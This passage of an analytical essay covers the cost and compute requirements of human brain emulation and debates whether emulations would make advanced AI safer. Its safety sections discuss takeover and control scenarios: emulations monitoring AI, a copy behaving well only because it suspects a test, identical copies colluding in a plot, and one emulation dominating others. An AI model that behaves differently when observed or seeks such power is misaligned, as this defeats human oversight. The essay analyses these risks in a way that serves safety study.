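
A computer has to store every synapse, even the idle ones. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, within the range of one to three petabytes that State of Brain Emulation gives for a human brain. Extra records for learning rules, such as how active each synapse has been recently, bring the total to about five petabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces that to 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 of them, which the memo rounds to 40,000.

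The memo gets from there to its central figure of 20,000 by pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. Real brains have a few very strong synapses and many weak ones, so a model might work without the weak ones. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation. Pruning is especially risky for an individual emulation, because some of the person's memories might depend on the deleted synapses.

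Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. The number of emulations the world could run depends on its stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million in January 2026, while *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock would reach 50 to 70 million by the end of 2026. The table uses 50 million because *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the amount added each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year.

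| Pruning | Memory | H100s per emulation | Cost per hour | Emulations on all the world's AI chips | Emulations on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Moderate | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,250 | 12 |

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, which would double the numbers in the last two columns. However, H100-equivalents measure computing speed, and emulation mostly needs memory. The supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as a leading machine of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. If the speed of AI chips also grows faster than their memory, a million H100-equivalents will hold fewer emulations each year.

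A project that bought its own computer might pay well below the rental price. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so in theory it could hold one unpruned emulation and run it at about human speed. Leading supercomputers typically cost about $600 million, which over five years is about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff.

### How fast an emulation could think

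An emulation that thought faster would do more work for each hour of rent. The memo puts the limit for its 20,000-chip design at about five times human speed. Each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons, and all the chips must finish a step and exchange spikes before any can start the next. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds, and the arithmetic for the neurons takes about 11 of them. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for the synapses and messages between chips. At ten times human speed, each step can take ten microseconds, which is less than the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes.

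The memo's own figures for memory traffic imply a lower maximum speed. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the chip must read and rewrite about 64 bytes. If 100 trillion synapses remain after pruning and each receives one spike a second, the traffic is about 6 petabytes a second. The 20,000 chips could move 60 petabytes a second in ideal conditions, but scattered reads like these achieve only 10–30% of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. The emulation would then run at between one and three times human speed.

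Adding chips would help at first, because each would have fewer neurons and synapses to simulate. Eventually the messages between chips would take too long. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a message takes about a microsecond per hop through the network of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. At 100 times human speed, an entire simulation step would last only one microsecond.

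Good scheduling can hide some of this delay. Spikes take time to travel through a real brain, and in Feng and colleagues' simulation they arrive an average of 76 steps after the neuron fires. The computer can therefore send most messages before they are needed and keep calculating while they travel. But the shortest connections have a delay of one step, so some messages must always arrive before the next step can be calculated.

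Hanson assumed much faster minds. For ten months to feel like ten centuries, emulations would have to think about 1,200 times as fast as people. Each simulation step would then last 83 nanoseconds, long enough for a signal to travel about 17 metres through optical fibre. A cluster of 20,000 chips is bigger than that. The hardware would need to be far more compact, and neurons that are close together in the brain would have to be simulated on the same chip.

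### The largest simulations so far

Nobody has reported running a human-scale model at close to human speed. The simulation in *Digital Twin Brain* used about 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 the speed of a real brain, according to Schons. If an emulation on the memo's 20,000 chips were equally slow, an hour of its thinking would cost $4.8 million.

Smaller models have been slow too. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 4.1 million neurons from the visual areas of a macaque's cortex. The model ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics chips of a 2017 design. They calculate that their software could fit 20 billion neurons, more than the human cortex has, and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer.

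The largest simulation so far is CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues described in September 2026. It has 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 11.2 million of LineShine's processor cores. Feng and colleagues don't report its speed relative to a real brain.

CerebroSim's synapses are random and never change, so the computer can regenerate them by the same procedure whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use by 78%. An emulation would have to store each synapse, because a real person's synapses depend on a lifetime of experience and no such procedure exists for generating them.

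The memo's $40,000 figure therefore assumes software that runs a more complicated model at least 120 times as fast as the only human-scale simulation with a published speed, on a cluster of similar size. Newer chips would supply part of that improvement. The rest is plausible, since few engineers have worked on the problem, but nobody has yet reached that speed, so the figure is based on what the hardware should be able to do.

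### The price of an hour's work

The memo assumes that a senior human expert costs $200 an hour. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and thinks at one to three times human speed would cost $13,000 to $40,000 for each hour of human-equivalent work, or about 65 to 200 times as much as the expert. At the memo's top speed of five times, it would still cost 40 times as much. Hanson based his argument about falling wages on a running cost of $30,000 a year, but $40,000 an hour is about $350 million a year.

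These figures leave out the cost of the scan. If the scan cost $4 billion and a single emulation ran continuously at human speed for ten years, the scan would add about $46,000 to the cost of each hour. With 25 copies running for the same time, it would add less than $2,000 to each copy's hourly cost.

AI is far cheaper than a biological or emulated human. The memo's 2026 prices for leading models are $10 to $30 per million output tokens. A 2,000-word document is about 3,000 tokens, so a model can write one for three to nine cents. An emulation running at human speed that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much.

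This comparison is unfair to the emulation, because a person who spends three hours on a document does much more than type it. An AI model that reasoned at length and wrote several drafts might use a million tokens, at a cost of $10 to $30. The emulation would then cost 4,000 to 12,000 times as much.

The price of a finished job is a better guide. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an AI model studied security fixes for the Firefox browser and worked out how to attack six versions that didn't yet have them. Each attack cost about $1,000, which would buy five hours of the human expert's time or 90 seconds on the emulation's computer.

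The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, based on the memo's estimate that each copy needs 8 to 16 H100s. If the models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each, the number falls to 200. Both figures understate AI's advantage, because one copy of a model usually serves many users at once.

These comparisons all assume that AI can do the job as well as the person could. If it can't, a few emulations might pay for themselves. At $13,000 per hour of work, an emulation's work would have to be worth about $27 million in a 2,000-hour year to break even. Some chief executives are paid that much, but much of their value may depend on relationships and legal authority that an emulation would not automatically have.

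### Ways to make emulation cheaper

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. The figure is similar if 170 trillion synapses each receive one spike a second and each spike takes six operations. About 15 H100s could do that much arithmetic for $30 an hour, which is less than the human expert charges.

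Carlsmith's estimate covers any software that could do the same tasks, which might be an ordinary AI model that copies nothing from a brain. An emulation of an individual has to store data on that person's synapses. Even at one byte per synapse, instead of the original 16, the data would fill the memory of about 2,100 H100s, which would cost more than $4,000 an hour. To get near $30 an hour, researchers would have to find out which details of the synapses they can leave out.

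Replacing the five-compartment neurons with simpler point neurons would cut the neurons' arithmetic by a factor of at least 80. But Schons estimates that a model of the human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would still need about 20,000 graphics chips, and these too would spend most of their time moving data.

Special-purpose chips look more useful, because they can keep memory beside the circuits that need it and do very little until a spike arrives. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a system that runs a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time, and a design that might reach 100 times. The patch has roughly 80,000 neurons, about a millionth of the number in a human brain. Larger systems of this kind are short of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Hala Point, an Intel machine with 1.15 billion neurons but only 128 billion synapses. Storing the synapses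 of one human brain would take more than 1,300 of these machines.

A computer designed for emulation could also rely more on ordinary memory, which is slower than the memory on AI chips but much cheaper. Each LineShine node has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory. The computer could keep idle synapses in ordinary memory until a spike arrived, though this would make the traffic problem worse. Custom chips and cheaper memory together might cut the price tenfold, but this is a guess. Even then, an hour of work would cost $1,300 to $4,000.

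The remaining option is to train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, which AI developers call distillation. Developers would run the emulation to produce examples, then adjust the network until it responds in the same way. This is the only one of these proposals that could plausibly make a digital person cheaper than a living one. If the network were no bigger than a current AI model, it would run on 8 to 16 chips for $16 to $32 an hour.

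The cost of training depends on what the network can learn from. If developers can split the brain into regions and train a network to copy the activity of each, a few minutes of running the emulation would produce an enormous amount of data. If they have to rely on what the emulation says, a year of it talking for 16 hours a day at 30 bits a second would produce only about 80 megabytes, and running it for that year at human speed would cost $350 million.

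The memo offers a guess that a small network could learn fairly cheaply how an emulation would respond over the next few seconds, but it expresses much less confidence about learning how the person's beliefs and character would develop over months or years. To learn that, developers might have to run the emulation for years, and the emulated person might object. Like the chatbot trained on a diary, the small network would also be a simulation of the person, but it would be trained on a far more complete record.

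### Whether AI would get cheaper as fast

Cheaper chips would help both emulation and AI. If the price of computing halved every two years, running an emulation would cost as much after 12 to 15 years as a human expert does today. AI would be much cheaper than that by then, if its cost keeps falling at the tenfold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

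Emulation software might improve faster than AI for a few years, because so few people have tried to make it efficient and AI could do much of the programming. But the programmers would have to preserve the workings of a particular brain. AI developers can redesign anything, and they don't have to simulate the parts of a brain that control breathing or balance to build a system that drafts contracts. A network distilled from an emulation would compete with networks of the same size trained specifically for the job.

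The chips may also stay expensive. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce it. Anyone who wanted to run an emulation would have to outbid companies that could use the same 20,000 chips to run thousands of AI workers. An employer would have little reason to do so unless the work specifically needed a human mind.

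## Whether emulations would make the arrival of advanced AI safer

Safety is the main reason to want specifically human minds on computers once AI can do most other work more cheaply. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI far more capable than people will act as people would want, a problem researchers call alignment. Advocates of emulation think emulated people could help solve it, because they would start with human values. Critics think emulations would arrive too late to help, and that work on them might speed up AI in the meantime.

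### Copying trusted people

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagined a race to build AI in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures during that lead.

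Salamon's 2011 abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, adds three ways emulations might help. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could choose its candidates, and design institutions for them, before the technology existed. Fast copies could also monitor later, less humanlike AI systems. Finally, emulations would have far more thinking time per unit of computing power, so they could work out the theory of a safe design instead of relying on brute force. In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer, though people who attend such workshops are not a random sample.

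Current estimates of running costs badly weaken this case. Emulated researchers running at one to five times human speed would get only 4 to 20 subjective years out of a four-year lead. One percent of the world's AI chips would run about 25 emulations, and renting those chips would cost almost $9 billion a year.

Timing is a bigger problem. In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward enough to reduce the risk from AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists three conditions: AGI must not be very close, extra effort must be able to speed up emulation substantially, and the effort must not create other serious risks. If forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are roughly right, the first condition fails. The second looked easier to meet in 2023 than it does now. Nectome's founder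 told the workshop that uploading a person might be possible within five years, with a scan costing less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has completed even a mouse connectome.

Salamon's talk suggests a way around emulation's late arrival. A limited AI, kept under partial control, could develop emulation, and the emulations could then design more advanced AI. This plan fits the present situation much better than the original one, but it requires AI developers to stop at the limited AI and wait. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers that unlikely without a worldwide halt to AI development.

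Some supporters would accept an emulation that stays accurate for only a short time. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong, one of them suggests organising many such copies into a hierarchy, where each would work on a small piece of a problem, pass other pieces to further copies, and judge the results. The post's author doubts that copies lasting two minutes, or even thirty, could make progress this way, because they could not tell good work from bad. The author thinks five to ten hours might be enough, and a month probably would be.

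These figures are guesses, but a frozen emulation would not last nearly that long. If safety research needs copies that last for hours, it also needs at least some of the learning rules. Each ten-hour run at human speed would cost about $400,000.

### Human values and small errors

Eon Systems, the company that connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, states its purpose in the title of a web page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. *Upload the Human*, apparently a draft of the company's homepage, makes the stronger claim that a digital human is "aligned by definition". That is true only if alignment means having some human's values. Many people with healthy brains have been cruel or hungry for power, so safety depends heavily on who is copied and what the copy is able to do.

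Eth (2017) makes a more careful argument in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Minor mistakes in an emulation might do little harm, because brains tolerate small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, and nobody has comparable experience with AI. Even a malicious emulation would at first be one human-level mind among billions, and no individual human has managed to take over the world.

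Mistakes in an emulation may not remain tolerable over long periods, because small errors in the learning rules can add up. The LessWrong memo warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

The way researchers fill gaps in the model could make this worse. If they can't measure how some synapses change, they might train that part of the model until the emulation performs well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such training will find a mechanism that works more easily than it will find the one a human brain uses. The emulation could behave like a person for thirty seconds, then become less human as the trained parts come to dominate its behavior. Tests of skill would not reveal the problem, and good results might hide it.

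Commercial pressure would add to the danger, because a company might sell an emulation that was capable but not yet faithful. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) wanted the first widely used emulations to be mentally stable and humane, but took seriously the possibility that untrustworthy ones would come first.

A commenter on the LessWrong post who supports emulation replies that progress would at least be visible. Ordinary people could give a mouse and its emulation the same tests and compare the results, whereas nobody can check an AI's values against an original. This is an advantage because a project could find many of its errors in animals before it emulated a person, although such tests help less with honesty or loyalty.

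### The temptations of power

A faithful copy of a decent person might still behave badly. At a 2019 Carboncopies workshop, summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Koene asked whether emulation would help humanity keep up with AI or allow a single bad actor to dominate everyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that if some emulations became far more intelligent than everybody else, the rest would depend on their goodwill, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

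Some safety plans would deliberately give an emulation power. *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes combining imperfect human uploads with narrower AI systems to guard the world against dangerous AI. The guard would need to monitor other people's computers and stop their projects, and few people have ever held that much authority without being accountable to someone.

Copying removes one of the usual protections against abuse of power. Suppose each of 100 officials independently has a 5% chance of joining a plot that needs at least 50 of them. The plot will almost never succeed. If all 100 are copies of one person and face the same choice, they may all decide the same way, in which case the plot has about a 5% chance of succeeding. Using copies of several different people would restore some of the protection, but each additional person would have to be scanned.

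Eth thinks public debate over whom to upload would favour people of better than average character. This is plausible for a first government project with a handful of candidates. Eth accepts that this would be less likely in a competitive market, where companies would choose the emulations that earned the most.

Salamon's answer, like Shulman's, is to test a saved emulation repeatedly before giving its copies any power. For example, a project could offer it bribes or a chance to escape and see what it does. Such tests would be valuable, but the emulation might behave well because it suspects a test. It would also be hard to convincingly simulate holding real power for ten years.

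### Whether AI would be easier to check

The memo argues that developers will be able to see more of what goes on inside an AI than inside an emulation, and will have put much more effort into designing and testing the AI. Both would be software, and researchers could record every value in either, so any advantage in understanding the AI would have to come from experience. By the time an emulation exists, thousands of researchers may have spent years studying the insides of AI systems, and AI will have helped them.

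AI's advantage of being easier to understand is small at present, because researchers still can't fully explain how language models reach their answers. But developers can retrain an AI that misbehaves and build the next one to be easier to study. Altering an emulated brain would be more likely to damage the person, and the reason for using an emulation is to keep the person intact.

A more modest proposal is for AI developers to study or consult an emulation as a specimen of human values. According to the memo, language models have already learned a great deal about human moral reasoning from text, and researchers can interview living people without a fatal brain scan. One emulation would also represent only one person's values. An emulation would be most useful for learning what people would conclude after centuries of reflection, which surveys can't reveal. But it would have to run fast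 and stay faithful for a very long time, and it would probably arrive after the most important decisions about AI.

### Improving an emulation step by step

The most ambitious plan is to make an emulated person more intelligent in small steps until they are a superintelligence that still cares about people. If the person became colder or less honest, researchers could restore an earlier copy and try a different change.

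If each improvement had a 1% chance of damaging the person's values without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such failure after 100 improvements would be 63%. If better tests caught nine in ten of these failures, it would fall to about 10%. The plan therefore depends on very good tests, and testing gets harder as the emulation becomes more intelligent than its testers.

According to the memo, the first steps might not be safe, because slight changes in brain chemistry already alter personality and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that any change may have effects elsewhere. Eth thinks this offers some safety, because an emulation could not improve itself as quickly as an AI might, and people would have longer to intervene.

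Competition would make slow, careful improvement difficult. At the Carboncopies workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, suggested that giving up some of an emulation's humanity might bring another advantage. If so, the projects most willing to do so would pull ahead. Tallinn also questioned whether emulation could keep people competitive with AI at all, since little could have kept horses competitive with cars. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told the same workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI.

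### Which kind of AI should come first

Eth compares three pathways to AGI: building AI from scratch, borrowing the main features of the brain's design, and emulating a particular brain. Eth expects safety to fall and then rise along a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a brain. Brain-inspired AI would be the least safe, because it would be messier than AI built from scratch but would not inherit compassion or other human values. An emulation would be just as messy but would inherit those values.

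Bostrom agrees that brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous of the three, but seems to prefer AI built from scratch to emulation. AI without the brain's limits will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so humanity must get through its arrival sooner or later. If emulation comes first, humanity faces two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Eth replies that the second transition would be safer if emulations managed it. They could think faster than living people and would probably be unusually capable. Suppose *a* is the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *w* is the risk from the arrival of emulation, and *b* is the risk from AI that emulations later build. Emulation first is safer if

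*w* + (1 − *w*) · *b* < *a*

If *a* is 20% and *w* is 5%, the extra transition is justified only if emulations reduce the risk from AI to below about 16%, which doesn't seem impossible.

The calculation changes if a project that aims for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI by mistake. Suppose brain-inspired AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that emulations would otherwise cut the risk from AI to 10%. Aiming for emulation is then safer only if the chance of producing brain-inspired AI is below about 22%. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends at least as much on what a failed emulation project would produce as on how good emulations would be.

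Eth's comparison predates large language models. In 2017, explaining fairness or happiness to an AI seemed extremely difficult. Language models can now discuss both at length, so much of the remaining difficulty is in getting an AI to apply these concepts in its actions. AI built without copying the brain has also arrived before emulations, so the choice Eth described now matters mainly for future development.

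### Whether the research would speed up AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a faithful human emulation would be very helpful, but objects to the research needed to make one. Emulation requires many separate discoveries, and the easier ones will come first. A project that has worked out how the cortex learns, for example, may still be far from reproducing a person. AI companies could copy the learning method, scale it up and train it for their own purposes, without copying the parts of the brain that make people care about each other. The post concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would probably do harm, and that most projects would end up in that range.

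Starting with animals doesn't avoid this problem, because a company could enlarge an emulated mouse cortex many times and train it as an AI. The work would also be hard to keep secret, because scanning a human brain would be a large industrial project. Some people are already looking for what the post warns about. Flourish, a company named in the post, has raised $500 million and employs a neuroscientist who wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

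The memo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at how much neuroscience has contributed to AI so far. It estimates that about 20% of the major advances in the field's whole history owe something to neuroscience, but only about 5% of those in the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. From this and from research spending, it assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of future progress in AI. An extra $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, so AI would arrive sooner by

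0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

With the memo's lowest assumptions the figure is 0.2 days, and with its highest it is about four.

An average can hide a small chance of something much worse. Bringing AGI forward by one day on average could mean one day for certain, or about a one in 1,800 chance of five years. In one scenario in the memo, there is a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years of progress. That would raise neuroscience's share to 10% and the estimate to between two and three days. But the calculation still treats money for emulation as ordinary neuroscience funding, even though emulation researchers would be looking specifically for the mechanisms that AI companies might want.

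Both sides could be right about different projects. A $100 million programme would probably discover little that AI companies could use, because it would not get very far. A programme large enough to produce a human emulation would have to understand much more of the brain, and past experience offers little guidance about whether AI companies could use what it learned. The post attributes the lack of spillover so far to neuroscience being hard and having made little progress. This fits the evidence but can't be tested until neuroscience gets further.

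The danger also depends on which part of the brain researchers study. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, agrees that a project aimed at human emulation would probably do harm but defends mapping connectomes. Byrnes thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns. A connectome would add little to this knowledge, since it records one moment and scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. It would add much more to the study of innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, which seem to depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons. At the current rate of about ten groups a year, characterising them all would take centuries. The post's author is sceptical, partly because a map of the whole brain would also include the cortex.

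Sandberg and Koene concluded at the Carboncopies workshop that emulation might not help AI much, because copying a brain doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Hanson's comparison of emulation to porting software rests on the same idea. This is reassuring as long as researchers can simply copy the brain. The more they have to fill gaps by training or by working out what a circuit does, the more they will learn that AI companies could use.

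One commenter on the post thinks spillover hardly matters, because AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience. The author replies that this view undermines the case for emulation, because if an emulated person could improve themselves enough to protect the world from AI, their brain must contain some ability that AI lacks, and somebody could extract it. This is an objection to turning an emulation into a superintelligence, but it is weaker against using emulations as trusted researchers or overseers, who would be valuable for their character even if AI could match all their skills.

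### Emulation during a pause in AI development

If AI development continues at full speed, emulations will probably arrive too late to affect it. The memo is therefore about how valuable they would be if governments agreed to halt AI development. In July 2026, six writers, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote AI 2027, published a plan to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

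Suppose that a halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, and that emulation takes *T* months to develop. The chance that the halt lasts until emulation is ready is e^(−*hT*). If extra funding makes emulation ready *D* months sooner, that chance rises by

e^(−*h*(*T* − *D*)) − e^(−*hT*) ≈ *hD* · e^(−*hT*)

when *D* is small. The gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means that the halt is expected to last exactly as long as emulation takes. It then equals *D*/(e*T*). The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, so the largest possible gain is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

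| Expected length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

A very short halt would collapse before emulation was ready either way, and a very long one would last long enough either way.

The memo takes 0.3% as a realistic gain and multiplies it by three more guesses. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if they are, a 10% chance that countries could agree on a halt. If both hold, it assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. By this estimate, $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

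With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 24,000 lives at roughly $4,000 each, which many governments would consider a bargain. The memo still judges the investment probably not cost-effective, presumably on the assumption that other ways of reducing the same risk would achieve more for the money. It does allow that a smaller sum, $10 million, might be worth spending.

Raising both 10% guesses to 50% would make the investment 25 times as valuable. The fraction of the total time that the investment saves matters even more. If microscopes were the slowest step and early investment in factories cut the work from 26 months to 16, the chance of finishing before the halt collapsed could rise by as much as 18 percentage points. Under the memo's other assumptions, that would be worth about 60 times as much as the time saved by spending $100 million, though the factories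 would cost at least $600 million a year.

Other changes make the investment look worse. Under the formula, emulation succeeds even if it arrives the day before the halt collapses, but emulated researchers would need time to do something useful. If they needed two years, the halt would have to last 36 months, and the largest gain from saving 0.3 months would fall to 0.3%.

It matters most whether the halt begins before or after AI can do the research. The memo's figure of 12 months assumes that AI already can. If governments stopped AI well before then, emulation would have to rely mainly on human scientists, and even Schons's best case puts it about 21 years away. A halt with an expected length of ten years has only about a 12% chance of lasting 21. For emulation to be both quick and useful, governments would have to let AI become capable enough to run the laboratories, and then stop it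 from improving further.

A government would also have to decide whether the halt covered emulation research. One supporter commenting on the LessWrong post thinks funding emulation would be the safest option once countries had banned AGI research. The post's author replies that emulation research is AGI research, and would keep producing the ideas that the ban was meant to prevent. If so, speeding up emulation could raise *h*, the monthly chance of collapse. With *h* at 1/12, a 2.5% rise in *h* would cancel the benefit of finishing 0.3 months sooner.

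### Harm to the emulations themselves

An emulated person might feel what a living person feels. Robert Long, a philosopher who spoke at Foresight's 2023 workshop, called emulations an easy case among possible digital minds, because they would be so similar to people that treating them as conscious would be natural. Philosophers disagree about whether any software can be conscious, but an emulation project could not wait for them to settle the question.

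In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, researchers should assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original brain and treat it accordingly. This rule also covers animals. A failed mouse emulation might be in pain or terrified, and a project could run thousands of copies before anyone understood what was wrong. Researchers could also reduce suffering in ways that laboratories can't now, by blocking pain signals without the side effects of a drug or by stopping the program at once.

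*We probably shouldn't solve consciousness* argues for regulating neuroscience so that nobody learns how to create artificial consciousness. That would also restrict research on anaesthesia and brain injury. Saad (2025) takes the less drastic position that people should consider the moral consequences of how developers make emulations long before any exist, even though that may be decades away.

Emulated people would be unusually easy to harm. Anyone who controlled the computer could delete them, change their memories, or copy them without their knowledge. The Foresight Institute lists failed uploads, breaches of privacy and mistreatment among its main ethical concerns. A thief could put a stolen copy to work or interrogate it thousands of times, and the original would have no way to find out. Eckersley and Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the danger therefore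 depends heavily on computer security. Emulation becomes much more dangerous for everyone if thieves can easily take over other people's computers.

Emulations currently have no legal protection. After a destructive scan, the original person would be legally dead, their property would pass to their heirs, and the emulation would be a file belonging to whoever owned the hardware. It could not go to court to stop the owner from copying or deleting it. Consent given before the scan would not solve this, because a copy might later disagree with what the original signed. A poor imitation could also harm people. Brown, the MIT student quoted earlier, warns in the McGovern Institute's article that they might give up their health or independence for a digital model that isn't really them.

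Protecting emulations would remove some of the safety advantages that their advocates claim. Restarting a person a thousand times to test their loyalty means deleting a thousand copies, and restoring an earlier version after a bad change means deleting the later one. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent such methods. A project that ruled them out would have to judge its emulations much as people judge each other now, by their record and their behavior when they think nobody is watching.
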